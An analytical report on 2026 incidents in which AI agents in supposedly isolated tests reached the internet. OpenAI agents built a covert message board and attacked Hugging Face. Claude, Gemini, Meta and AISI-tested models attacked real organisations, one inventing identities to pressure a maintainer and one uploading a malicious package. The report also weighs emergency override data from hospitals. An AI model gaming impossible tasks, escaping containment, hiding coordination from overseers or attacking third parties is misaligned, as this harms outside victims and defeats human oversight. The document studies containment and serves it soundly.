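On Sunday 5 July, staff noticed unusual activity in the service while trying to recover it, and at 19:50 UTC they opened a security incident. They found unauthorised accounts and add-on programs. They took the service offline, kept a copy of its storage and cancelled the agents' credentials. A rebuilt service was online at 01:16 UTC on Monday 6 July, about five and a half hours after they opened the incident.

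The repair was sensible but limited. Staff removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the paths agents had used to become administrators, and restricted the kinds of requests agents could make. They also reported the flaw to the vendor.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days that two staff members of METR, an AI evaluation group, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent at OpenAI's offices. They report that OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the package service on 6 July, which OpenAI says erased all the old messages. They saw only one transcript from before the switch, and OpenAI's response was outside their remit, so most of what we know about the rebuild comes from OpenAI's own statements.

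At 12:56 UTC on 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new service failed. The new restrictions evidently blocked them, though OpenAI doesn't specify whether agents or staff made the attempts.

OpenAI approved a restart of its experiments on 7 July. The earliest runs that METR examined began at about 21:00 UTC that day, and OpenAI then launched tens of thousands of agents in parallel. At 00:06 on 8 July, agents reached a public bug-tracking page on the internet. By then the package service had been back for about 47 hours, and the hacking tests had been running again for perhaps only three.

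The agents had found a previously unknown flaw, different from the one staff had just blocked. By 16:01 they had a new way to leave one another messages. They didn't begin relaying outside requests at scale until 08:46 on 9 July. If that counts as the real escape, the gap after the rebuild was about 80 hours.

From 11 to 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face. METR estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to parts of its systems, and downloaded four private code repositories. The attack was already fading when Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July, because many of the agents had stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. METR suspects that some external process killed them but doesn't know what it was.

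Hugging Face noticed the intrusion by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether its data was affected. An alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July led OpenAI's responders to the agents, eleven and a half days after the first outside access. The responders began to stop the runs about five and a half hours later.

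Even then, they didn't immediately connect the two incidents. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives a chronology based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials it had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because of the attack.

### Was the restoration to blame?

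There is a reasonable case that the replacement was rushed. Five and a half hours is little time to work out how someone took over a service and build a new one. An internal team had seen the message board in May, and the on-call responders had seen it on 27 June, but the leaders of the response still didn't understand it. That knowledge hadn't reached the people who needed it to make the repair. They fixed the flaw they had found, and then OpenAI gave the same kind of agents the same kind of test with a new copy of the same software.

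A slower restoration might have gone better. If the leaders had known that agents had been reaching the internet through the package service for weeks, they might have kept that service away from hacking tests altogether, as OpenAI did after the second breach.

This is evidence that the restoration was quick and incomplete, but it is harder to show that haste caused the omissions. OpenAI left the hacking tests off for most of two days after the rebuild, and somebody approved the restart. No skipped approval or override was reported.

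The other reading starts from the 40 days when agents were already getting out during normal operation. Their activity then caused the outage. If the service had never failed, they would still have had administrator control of it and a working route to the internet. The repair took both away, at least for a couple of days. Agents had also been using other people's Hugging Face tokens since May, so an attack on the company didn't depend on anything that happened that weekend.

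The agents' motive for getting out also predated the repair. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. METR cites the test's creators, who estimate that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to attack in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and the rebuild didn't change the tasks.

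The second reading seems stronger. The rebuild was a missed chance to end a breach already under way, and there is no sign that it created a new opening. But OpenAI hasn't said whether the second flaw was already in the old copy of the service. If it was, as seems likely for a flaw in the vendor's software, agents could have found it in June without any outage. If the rebuild introduced it, through a new version or setting, the restoration would have caused the July escape, and the case would be the best available evidence for the reconnection view.

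For now we still classify the case as normal running, but note that the boundary had been restored only two days earlier, if we count from when the rebuilt service came online.

### One open link at four companies

OpenAI disclosed its breach on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests and began to search its own records for similar incidents. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By 24 July it had found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. The earliest known at the time was from April. On 27 July Anthropic notified the three organisations and Irregular, the testing firm. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

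In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set of runs with internet access that the first search had missed. They included a fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

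All four incidents happened in tests that Irregular had built. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but the connection was open by mistake. Fortune (2026) reported that the Claude models had exploited weaknesses in their test environments. This is misleading because the models didn't have to break through anything. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) more accurately distinguishes the configuration errors at Anthropic and Meta from an unknown flaw at OpenAI.

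Irregular soon reported similar incidents to its other customers. On 29 July it told OpenAI that one of OpenAI's models had got online from a test meant to be isolated. OpenAI (2026) explains that the test's fictional target happened to share its name with a real domain, and that the model attacked the real website. This breach was unrelated to the one at Hugging Face.

On 5 August, Meta confirmed that one of its AI models had hacked another company during testing. Willison (2026), in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, quotes a Meta spokesperson who blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Irregular described it as the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, according to The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026). Meta promised a full retrospective, but its early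 statements don't give the date of the breach or how long the connection had been open.

Google took longer to go public. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Gemini entered three companies' systems in May during one of Irregular's tests. Irregular says it notified the relevant laboratories in late July. Google confirmed the incidents only on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal had reported them, so a count of AI incidents made in August would have left Google out.

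The connection was probably open by mistake, since the on-the-record statements agree. Anthropic maintains that neither side knew it was open, and Irregular told the Journal that Gemini wasn't supposed to be able to get online. But *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said that Irregular's sandbox had internet access to make the tests realistic, and that the companies had never fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. By that account, Irregular opened the connection deliberately while its customers believed it was closed. Either way, the connection was open while tests ran as usual, and nobody has suggested that anyone opened it for a repair.

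These cases are weaker evidence than their number suggests for the view that everyday errors matter most. Anthropic had four incidents, Google three, and OpenAI and Meta at least one each, but all of them came from one firm's test environments and, as far as Irregular and its customers have explained, from one kind of mistake. When comparing causes, they are therefore closer to one case than to nine. Some may even have come from the same exercise, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each describe a fictional target that shared its name with a real one.

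The way these incidents came to light suggests that others like them remain unknown. Nobody's monitoring caught any of Anthropic's four incidents. Anthropic looked for them because OpenAI had published its own breach, and Irregular notified its other customers soon after Anthropic contacted it. If OpenAI's agents had stayed inside their sandbox in July, the connection at Irregular might still be open. Breaches through unnoticed openings are therefore probably undercounted, which would make the everyday view look weaker than it is.

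### How far the models were at fault

Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to a failure of test equipment and procedure than a failure of the models' alignment. The models had been told they were in a simulation, and they appeared to believe it. Anthropic revised this view in September. It now thinks the models interpreted the evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and recklessly pursued the task even when this could do harm. It also regrets making strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

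The most worrying case involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic later re-ran the model from various points in the transcript, with added evidence that the internet was real. The model became more willing to acknowledge possible harm, but it stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the scenario, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

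Claude Opus 4.7 realised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped its attack once it worked out that the target was real, which Anthropic found encouraging in July. In most of the later re-runs, however, the same model kept going, so stopping may have been luck. Google's case should be read with similar caution, because Gemini also reportedly stopped when it realised that the companies were real.

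Accidental gaps in isolation would be fairly harmless if models reliably stopped when they found one, but the re-runs suggest that testers can't count on that yet. The re-runs don't change how the incidents are classified, because the link was already open when each run started, and Anthropic still thinks that none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. The incidents also give little support to the argument that capable systems will always break out. In the three that Anthropic described in July, the models already had outside access and used basic techniques for the intrusions.

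### Open on purpose at the UK institute

AISI's incident began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's disclosure. AISI was comparing two simulated networks, using seven models and 122 runs. It had given the agents internet access to download tools. It had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models, and concedes it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The other nine runs must therefore have been Mythos 5's, about a fifth of its 43. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI has found no resulting harm.

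AISI noticed the incident on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network, and contained it within about an hour. This was much faster than in any other case whose timing is known. AISI may have been faster because it knew the link was open and so had some reason to watch it, but the monitoring wasn't designed for the test, and AISI admits a purpose-built monitor could have caught the behaviour sooner.

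No agent tried to break out of AISI's sandbox, so the case is more useful as evidence about why agents turn to outside systems. In some runs, a mistake in AISI's task prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. In two of Anthropic's incidents, Claude turned to the internet after it failed to reach its simulated target. OpenAI's agents were working on impossible tasks.

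A fault often preceded the search for a way out, which partly supports the earlier argument that a broken system gives an agent a reason to probe its boundary. But the faults were in the tasks, and they didn't lead anyone to open a connection because nobody was repairing them at the time and, in most cases, nobody knew about them.

### What earlier agents left behind

In several of these incidents, agents used material that other agents had left. The model that OpenAI began training on 11 June could read messages from earlier models on the package service, according to Willison. At AISI, one agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Also at AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol picked up an access token that another developer's agent had left in public view.

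In the most serious example, a later model used a stolen key to regain administrator access at OpenAI on 19 July. The dates don't support blaming the hurried clean-up of 5 and 6 July, because agents stole the key on 13 July, a week after the rebuild. The later model benefited from a breach that was still in progress and that nobody at OpenAI had yet noticed.

If OpenAI is right that the switch on 6 July erased the old messages, that part of the clean-up worked. The agents then reinvented the message board without those messages. According to METR's reconstruction, the agent that started the main new board noticed other agents' activity in the package service and worked out for itself that it could leave them notes. This is compatible with OpenAI's suspicion that training had made the idea more obvious to these agents.

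Leftover material therefore made several breaches worse, and in each case it did so during normal operation.

### Counting the cases

The table sorts the incidents by the state of the boundary, the route and the occasion. The last column shows how long after the first known crossing the people responsible recognised a security problem. The list is incomplete. For example, OpenAI mentions that its models accessed a few outside accounts in other evaluations but does not give the circumstances.

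| Case | Boundary | Route | Occasion | Time until noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, package service, from 26 May | Closed | Standing connection and barrier flaw | Normal running | About 40 days, although some staff saw signs earlier |
| OpenAI, web cache, 26 May | Open by design | Standing connection | Normal running | Unclear |
| OpenAI, package service, from 8 July, including the attack on Hugging Face | Newly restored | Standing connection and barrier flaw | Normal running, about 47 hours after a rebuild | 11 days |
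| Anthropic at Irregular, four incidents, the earliest in January | Open by mistake | Unnoticed opening | Normal running | Up to seven months |
| OpenAI at Irregular | Open by mistake | Unnoticed opening | Normal running | Unknown |
| Meta at Irregular | Open by mistake | Unnoticed opening | Normal running | Unknown |
| Google at Irregular, three incidents in May | Open by mistake | Unnoticed opening | Normal running | About two months |
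| AISI, 25 to 28 July | Open by design | Standing connection | Normal running | Up to three days |

There are five cases if the four rows for Irregular count as one. None happened during a temporary reconnection, emergency or otherwise. At most one of the five, the case involving the rebuilt package service, could count as evidence for the reconnection view.

All five incidents happened during everyday operation, which supports the view that everyday connections and errors are the weak point. The routes the agents took support it less strongly. In two incidents the agents needed a flaw in the barrier, which is good support for the view that isolation can't hold a capable system. The other three happened through everyday connections or errors, namely the web cache, Irregular's open link and AISI's deliberate access. AISI's agents were arguably never isolated, and without that case each view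 has two incidents in its favor.

Counting every incident at Irregular separately would raise the total to 13. Of these, 11 would support the everyday view and two would involve barrier flaws. At most one of the 13 would support the reconnection view.

The reconnection view could still be right about AI agents if incidents are judged by the harm they did. The attack on Hugging Face was probably the most harmful incident in the table, and it followed the only restoration. But that is a single case, and it supports the view only if the rebuild counts as a reconnection.

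## Emergency overrides and waivers in practice

A list of breaches includes only the emergency openings that went wrong. To judge how dangerous such openings are, we would also need to know how often people make them, how many were for real emergencies, and whether anyone reviews them afterwards. No AI developer seems to publish these figures for its own test environments. The best substitute is data from hospitals, because many of them let staff override the limits on access to patient records, keep a log of each override, and have let researchers or auditors see the logs.

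An override lets one person past a check on one occasion. A waiver sets the check aside in advance, for a period or for a group of people. If staff use an override often enough, their employer may replace it with a waiver to save effort.

### One use of break-glass access

*A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* notes that hospital clinicians who use break-glass access usually have to justify it. If the duty manager had followed a well-run procedure like this during the laboratory's Friday-night repair, the night would have gone a little differently.

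The duty manager first has to ask for access and give a reason. *Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses* (Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues, 2013) describes a hospital system in Porto that shows users a warning about the law protecting the record and the possible consequences of opening it. Users must then choose a reason or write one. The laboratory's form should also record which supplier needs the connection and for how long.

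The software usually grants the request at once, since the other approvers may be unavailable. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) proposes a stricter design for health records. The system works out which records are relevant to the emergency and issues a signed digital pass, or token, that states what the clinician may see and until when. A separate controller enforces those limits. The equivalent for the duty manager would be a pass that opens the firewall to one supplier until two in the morning.

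The system logs the access and may also alert someone immediately. Ferreira and colleagues mention emails, text messages and phone calls to a responsible person, who can then check whether the access was justified. Without an alert, the log is useful only if someone later reads it.

Access should then expire. Hystad (2014), in *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, a Norwegian master's thesis on access to patient records, lists time limits among the common safeguards, along with asking users for their password again and making them repeat the override for each further part of the record. At the laboratory, a time limit would have closed the firewall route even if the engineer had forgotten it. But it would not have removed the supplier's account or the technician's remote-support program, because neither depended on the duty manager's access.

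If the break-glass account has a shared password, the duty manager now knows it, and the engineer and the technician may have seen it too. Somebody needs to change it in the morning, along with any password the engineer gave the technician. Otherwise, the number of people who can open the firewall will grow with each emergency.

Finally, somebody other than the duty manager should compare the request with the log and the current state of the system. The Norwegian health sector's *Fact sheet 14 Access control* requires staff to document their reason for each emergency access, and their organisation to follow up every case as a nonconformity, a departure from the rules that needs explaining. At the laboratory, a review on Monday would probably have found the supplier's account.

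### Two kinds of exception in Norway

In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, Rostad and Edsberg (2006) examined the access logs of a hospital where staff relied heavily on exceptions. They concluded that staff used exceptions too often and too widely for them to count as exceptional. The log was too large to check for misuse, and many of the recorded reasons were preset or uninformative.

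Most of these exceptions may not have been emergencies, so they may be weaker evidence against emergency access than they seem. Hystad explains that Norwegian hospital systems have two main kinds of exception. One is for real emergencies. The other is a general exception for staff who have an ordinary, legitimate need that the access rules didn't foresee, for instance because a patient has moved to another department.

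Rostad later counted both kinds at eight hospitals in central Norway. In one month, according to Hystad's summary, staff used the general exception 54,096 times, or 17% of all the times anyone opened a record, and emergency access 67 times. Hystad gives the second figure as 0.07% of the total, but the counts work out at about 0.02%, or roughly one in 4,700.

Emergency access therefore stayed rare at these hospitals, though perhaps only because staff had an easier exception for everything else. Other Norwegian figures are easy to misread if they combine the two kinds of exception. For example, *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study in which 12,298 staff, about 45% of users, opened roughly half of 100,000 patient records by authorising themselves. It describes self-authorisation as an emergency mechanism, but with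 numbers this large, most of the access was probably under the general exception.

Frequent use also seems to make people careless about the reasons they give. At Rikshospitalet, a large hospital in Oslo, the general exception accounted for about 15% of the documents that staff opened. A third of the heaviest users did not consciously choose the reason they gave. Of 17 frequent users interviewed, about half called the exception irritating and the other half said you get used to it.

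Similarly, nurses can override the locked cabinets that dispense medicines on hospital wards to take out a drug before a pharmacist has checked the prescription. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use of automated dispensing*, a review of research on these cabinets, found many studies that described unnecessarily frequent overrides. The suggested causes are everyday problems such as queues at the cabinet, late prescriptions, and confusion about which overrides the hospital allows.

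Sørlandet hospital in southern Norway replaced some overrides with what amounted to a permanent waiver. In 2012 it introduced a system that granted access to records based on decisions about each patient's treatment. The software couldn't accommodate everyone's work, and staff complained that using exceptions so often was cumbersome, so the hospital gave them wider permanent access than it had originally wanted. This presumably reduced the number of logged exceptions, but only because staff no longer needed one to open the same records.

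An AI laboratory could make the same trade. If the on-call engineer has to use break-glass access every week to fetch a package, somebody will eventually add a permanent firewall rule, and the number of emergency openings will fall to zero. That might be the right decision, since a permanent connection at least gets designed and monitored as one. But anyone who looked only at the break-glass log would think the sandbox had become better isolated.

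### Three doctors' worth of reasons

The Porto study is useful because it covers the periods before and after the hospital introduced its override. Portuguese law restricts genetic information to a defined group of health professionals. Until May 2009, the hospital's record system let other staff open genetic reports anyway. From then on, it showed them the warning and a prompt for a reason.

| | November 2007 to April 2009 | May 2009 to December 2012 |
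|---|---|---|
| Genetic reports available | 2,875 | 7,774 |
| Times authorised staff opened one | 159 | 567 |
| Times other staff opened one | 842 | 3,071 |
| Times other staff gave up at the warning | No warning yet | 2,537 |

Staff outside the authorised group opened about 47 reports a month before the change and about 70 a month after it. But the number of available reports nearly tripled, so unauthorised openings per available report fell by about 45%. There was no comparison hospital, and other things may have changed too, but it seems likely that having to stop and give a reason deterred some people.

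Ferreira and colleagues count the 2,537 abandoned attempts, 45% of the attempts by unauthorised staff, as accesses that the warning prevented. This probably overstates the warning's effect. In 93% of these cases the user simply closed the browser, and the people who used the override most also gave up most often. The researchers themselves suggest that some users may have closed the window several times before accepting that they had to go through it.

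The reasons users gave are more of a problem. They claimed urgency in 40% of the completed overrides. In 27% they chose the preset reason that they belonged, or should belong, to the authorised group, and in the remaining third they wrote their own. The most common written reason was that they were the patient's doctor and had ordered the test. That is a good reason to read a report, but it justifies changing the list of authorised staff rather than using an emergency override.

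The three heaviest users barely varied their answers in almost four years. One claimed urgency 134 times, another chose the option about belonging to the authorised group all 131 times, and the third wrote 124 times that they had asked for the test. These claims may all be true, but an answer repeated that often doesn't help a reviewer judge whether a particular case was urgent.

It isn't clear that anyone reviewed the reasons given for overrides. Ferreira and colleagues ask who, if anyone, was following them up, and how and when. Six overrides had no stated reason, although the system was supposed to require one.

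They were also unsure whether practice had really improved in 2012, when overrides with a reason in the user's own words fell by almost 60%. Staff might have become more careful, or they might have chosen the preset reasons instead. They might also have found the same information on paper or in another program, where their access was logged less closely. A laboratory that sees its emergency openings decline should probably check for new routers in the control panel before treating the decline as an improvement.

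### Emergencies that nobody remembered

Patients in Australia's national health record system, My Health Record, can set a code that restricts who sees their record. Health workers can override the code when there is a serious threat to someone's life, health or safety and they can't reasonably get consent, or when there is a serious threat to public health or safety. Each override automatically notifies the Australian Digital Health Agency, which runs the system.

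The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) examined the system in 2019. Monthly use of the override had risen from 80 in July 2018 to 205 in March 2019, which was still only about 0.1% of all access to the system. The record had a restriction to override in only 8.2% of cases. In the rest, the health worker had used the emergency function on a record that was already open to them.

Only about 0.1% of records had an access code, but these restricted records were far more common among the overrides, so staff were not using the function at random. Some evidently needed it, and most of the others probably misunderstood it. ANAO suggested better training.

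ANAO was more critical of what happened after each use. The agency asked the health workers' organisations to explain every emergency access, and kept detailed records of the replies. But some organisations never replied, and some of the replies indicated a possible breach of the law. The agency's written procedure for monitoring emergency access didn't cover what to do with the replies. Neither the agency nor the organisations had reported any of these cases to the privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner.

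The regulator later did its own assessment, OAIC's *My Health Record Emergency Access* (2024), in which it asked 150 general practices and 150 pharmacies how often they had used the override. According to the agency's central log, all 300 had used it at least once in 2022. By then, Australian health workers were using it 6,557 times a year.

Of the 222 that answered this question, 145 said they had not used it at all, and only 37 gave the right number. Some of the others may have been careless with the survey, but carelessness doesn't easily explain 145 wrong answers of "never", so the people in charge mostly didn't know how often it had been used.

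The respondents' own records would not have helped much, because only 28% said they recorded each emergency access, and all but one of those records appeared incomplete. Fewer than 13% reviewed their system's access logs. Almost half of the 89 organisations with a written policy on keeping such records admitted they didn't keep them.

The evidence of abuse is weaker. Just 14 respondents (5%) gave only reasons that the law doesn't authorise. But more than 63% selected no reason that matched the function's intended purpose, partly because many thought they never used it. Others had used it with the patient's consent, which may be legal but isn't an emergency, and some health workers had used it to look at their own records.

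Sixteen organisations said they had found possible or actual misuse, which the law required them to report to both the agency and the regulator. Six said they told the agency and five said they told the regulator, but the regulator could confirm only three of those five reports.

The OAIC chose its sample partly to include organisations with a high privacy risk, so the results may be worse than the national average. They also come from small businesses, most of which had seven or fewer people with access to the system. Still, we know how poor the local records were only because a separate organisation kept a complete log. If the OAIC had relied only on the practices and pharmacies, it would have concluded that most of them never used the override. An AI laboratory that asks its engineers how often they opened the sandbox last year may get similarly inaccurate answers.

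### What happens without an override

Hospitals keep overrides despite these problems because a doctor who can't see a patient's allergies might kill the patient. Hystad cites Rostad's observation that most safety-critical systems, such as railway signals and nuclear plants, deny access when there is doubt, while health systems allow it.

Access rules get in the way of work. In a Norwegian survey of 395 doctors, medical secretaries and radiographers, 26.5% said that a lack of access had prevented them from doing a task, and 5.1% had at least once avoided reading something they should have read because the system would log it. In another survey, of 264 staff in Oslo, 14.7% agreed at least slightly that the thought of the log had stopped them in this way. But the hospitals did have misuse to guard against, since 17.6% of the first group admitted to having read a record without a professional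 reason.

In one clear case among the AI incidents of 2026, a safeguard obstructed an emergency response. When Hugging Face investigated the July attack, safety filters interfered with the commercial models it wanted to use.

According to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, the commercial models that Hugging Face tried first were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face says they "refused a large part of that work", and it replaced them with an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

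The refusals are understandable. To analyse an attack, an investigator has to show the model the attacker's commands, and a request to explain them looks much the same whether it comes from the victim or another attacker. Hugging Face had a real emergency but no quick way to prove it. Unlike the doctors in Porto, its investigators couldn't click through a warning and give a reason.

The investigators could, however, use a different model, and they got the help they needed from one whose use Anthropic could neither log nor review. This is uncomfortable for anyone who wants safeguards to hold. Strict controls can push legitimate users towards systems with fewer controls, just as some staff in Porto may have gone back to paper.

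If an AI provider offered a break-glass override that lifted its safeguards for anyone who claimed to be under attack, attackers would make that claim too. A hospital knows who its doctors are and can discipline them afterward if they misuse an override, whereas an AI provider may know little more about a customer than their payment card details.

The alternative is to check people before the emergency. OpenAI's trusted access programme, which Hugging Face later joined, is closer to a waiver than an override, since OpenAI decides in advance who qualifies. No public count exists of how often safety filters have blocked people investigating real attacks, or of how many people have misused such programmes. The case for these programmes therefore depends mostly on one well-documented incident and on common sense.

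None of this involved opening an isolated system. The case supports having some kind of emergency exception, but it doesn't show how dangerous emergency reconnections are.

### From patient records to isolated computers

The most important difference between hospitals and AI laboratories here is probably what an override does. A doctor who breaks glass reads one patient's record, and when the session ends, the harm is limited to what the doctor has learned. An engineer who opens a firewall lets traffic through, perhaps in both directions, and whatever crosses can stay after the link has closed. An expiry time therefore protects a hospital much better than it protects a laboratory.

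An automatic time limit on access is a particularly poor safeguard for urgent deployment. If the manager puts the agent's repair onto the live servers tonight through a link that closes after an hour, the unreviewed code will keep running after the link closes. To limit the risk as an expiring pass does, the laboratory would have to put a deadline on the code itself, for instance by removing it on Friday unless the review is finished by then. Customers who were told the hole was fixed may object to having it reopened.

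The threat is different too. Hospitals mainly worry about curious staff. A warning and a request for a reason can deter them because they know that the log exists and that they can lose their jobs. An agent inside a sandbox never sees the warning, because the engineer asks for the override and the agent only benefits from the opening. The agent may also be able to interfere with the log if the laboratory keeps it somewhere the agent can reach.

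Another difference favours the laboratory. Hospitals often say, with some justification, that their logs are too large to review. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011) cites the University of Michigan Health System, which logged over 4 million accesses in a week. Even if the eight Norwegian hospitals had checked only the 54,096 general exceptions, at just five minutes each, the work would have taken about 4,500 hours a month, or around 30 full-time reviewers.

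*Explanation-Based Auditing* proposes using software to find innocent explanations for as many accesses as possible, such as an appointment between the doctor and the patient, so that people need to review only the rest. A Norwegian pilot instead used a program that looked for unusual patterns. It gave 150 of about 7.3 million accesses an especially high score, and the hospital passed 29 of these to managers. Hystad doesn't report how many turned out to be snooping, so we can't tell how well the program worked or how much it missed.

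A laboratory doesn't need anything that sophisticated. If it makes one emergency opening a month and somebody spends a full day reviewing each, the work takes 12 days a year. Reviewing the Norwegian hospitals' 67 emergency accesses in a month would also have been manageable, at about eight per hospital. The number of emergency openings doesn't excuse a laboratory from reviewing them, unless there are so many that they are no longer exceptions.

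Australia's experience suggests, though, that having few overrides to review isn't enough. Many of the practices and pharmacies had used the override only a handful of times, which should have been easy to review, but most of them didn't know it had been used. The central agency could ask about every case, but it did little with the worrying answers. Nobody had the job of following each case to the end.

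The habits seen in hospitals seem likely to carry over to AI containment. As far as anybody knows, engineers are no more careful than nurses, doctors and pharmacists, and an engineer working at midnight is about as likely to give "urgent" as the reason for an override. If the normal route is slow, people will probably use the override for ordinary work and later underestimate how often they did so. The frequencies are much less certain to carry over. The figure of one in 4,700 comes from Norwegian hospitals in one month, and we have no reason to expect a similar figure for AI sandboxes.

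### Waivers without an end date

The hospital evidence is also relevant to decisions made outside emergencies. AISI's decision to give its test agents open internet access, which it was slow to revisit, was in effect a waiver with no end date. Nobody used an emergency override on 25 July, the day the agents began to act against real people, so even a complete log of overrides would have had no entry for that day.

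Sørlandet's wider permissions were similar. The hospital had a sensible reason for them in 2012, and the staff who complained about constant exceptions were probably right. But a permanent permission doesn't prompt anyone to ask whether the reason still applies. Staff who use an override at least face that question each time, even if they usually pick the first option without much thought.

This makes it harder to use a count of overrides to test the claim that isolation fails mainly during emergency reconnections. A laboratory with strict rules will record many overrides because its staff often need them, while one with generous waivers will record few, even though its agents may have far more access. If both suffer a breach, the strict laboratory's is more likely to happen during a recorded emergency, and the other's is more likely to look like normal operation. That difference would come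 from how each laboratory grants access, but we could easily mistake it for evidence about emergencies.

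## Share of failures and rate of failure

People who agree about when every known breach happened can still disagree about whether emergency reconnections are the weak point, because some judge by the share of breaches that happen during reconnections and others by the number of breaches per hour of reconnection.

### Ten breaches at a hundred laboratories

Suppose 100 similar laboratories each isolate a system for 8,720 hours of the year and reconnect it for the other 40. Together they have ten breaches that year, three of them during reconnections.

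| | Reconnected | Normal running |
|---|---|---|
| Hours at all 100 laboratories | 4,000 | 872,000 |
| Breaches | 3 | 7 |
| Share of breaches | 30% | 70% |
| Hours per breach | About 1,300 | About 125,000 |

The share of breaches during reconnections is only 30%, but the rate per hour is about 93 times as high as in normal running:

(3 ÷ 40) ÷ (7 ÷ 8,720) ≈ 93

The number of laboratories cancels out, so the calculation needs only the hours for one of them.

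Now suppose an investigator discovers that one of the three intruders had actually got in the night before the repair, through the package proxy. That case moves to normal running. The share falls to 20% and the ratio to about 55:

(2 ÷ 40) ÷ (8 ÷ 8,720) ≈ 55

Chance also matters with so few breaches. If the ten breaches were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the original ratio would run from about 16 to 410. The laboratories could be fairly sure that reconnections were more dangerous per hour, but not how much more. A high ratio is also easy to get when reconnections are rare. The 40 hours are less than half a percent of the year, so even one reconnection breach among the ten would give a ratio of 24.

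### What each figure is good for

Making reconnections safer can prevent only the share of breaches that occur during them. If the laboratories made every reconnection perfectly safe, they would still have seven breaches a year. Halving the risk of normal running would prevent three or four of those.

The rate of failure is a better guide than the share to where an hour of monitoring would prevent the most breaches. If a person watching the boundary could stop any breach, the laboratories would need about 1,300 hours of watching for each breach stopped during reconnections, and about 125,000 for each one stopped during normal running. One working week a year would cover a laboratory's reconnections, whereas covering the rest of the year would take about five full-time staff. It would make sense to start with the reconnections, even though most breaches happen at other times.

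Neither figure shows whether shorter reconnections would help. If the risk grows with the time the link is open, halving the 40 hours should prevent one or two of the three breaches. If the risk comes from a single act, such as plugging in the technician's laptop, closing the link an hour earlier won't help much, and the laboratories should measure breaches per opening instead.

The same method could test the narrower claim about emergencies. Suppose 36 of the 40 hours were planned and four were emergencies, and one of the three breaches happened in an emergency. The breach rate in emergencies would be 4.5 times the planned rate, but that ratio would depend entirely on one breach.

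### Accidents when plants start up and shut down

Refineries and chemical plants also have to interrupt normal running to repair and restart equipment, and people have counted their accidents for decades. According to *Tame Your Transient Operations*, a 2010 Chemical Processing article by the ExxonMobil engineers Ostrowski and Keim, a typical plant spends less than 10% of its time in transient operations, such as start-ups, shutdowns and emergencies, but at least half of safety incidents happen then. On those figures, an hour of transient operation would have, on average, at least nine times as many incidents as an hour of normal running.

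This is the closest thing to real evidence for the rate reading, but it isn't very solid. The article gives no record of hours to support the 10%. For the incidents, it relies on earlier work by the consultant I. M. Duguid. *Analysis of Past Incidents in the Process Industries* (Duguid, 2008) found that the plant was not in normal operation in 45% of 1,000 incidents. The share ranged from 37% to 50% between periods. At 45%, the ratio would be at least seven.

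The definition of a transient operation probably inflates the ratio too, because Ostrowski and Keim include runaway reactions and escapes of dangerous material. If a reaction gets out of control during ordinary production and causes an explosion, the explosion counts as happening during a transient operation. An AI laboratory could make the same mistake. Agents that had already got out caused the July outage at OpenAI, so classifying the whole episode as incident response would wrongly attribute the breach to the repair that followed it.

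Repetition can make such figures look better supported than they are. The CSB, the US board that investigates chemical accidents, cites a "2010 study" for its statement that 50% of incidents occur during start-ups, shutdowns and other infrequent events. That study is Ostrowski and Keim's article, so the CSB's statement isn't independent support for the figure.

CSB also repeats an industry estimate that incidents happen five times more often during start-up than during normal operations. This goes back to a 1992 list of large property losses, and CSB doesn't specify whether the estimate compares incidents per hour or total incidents. If start-ups took 10% of the time and had five times as many incidents in total, the hourly incident rate would be 45 times as high during start-up as during normal operations.

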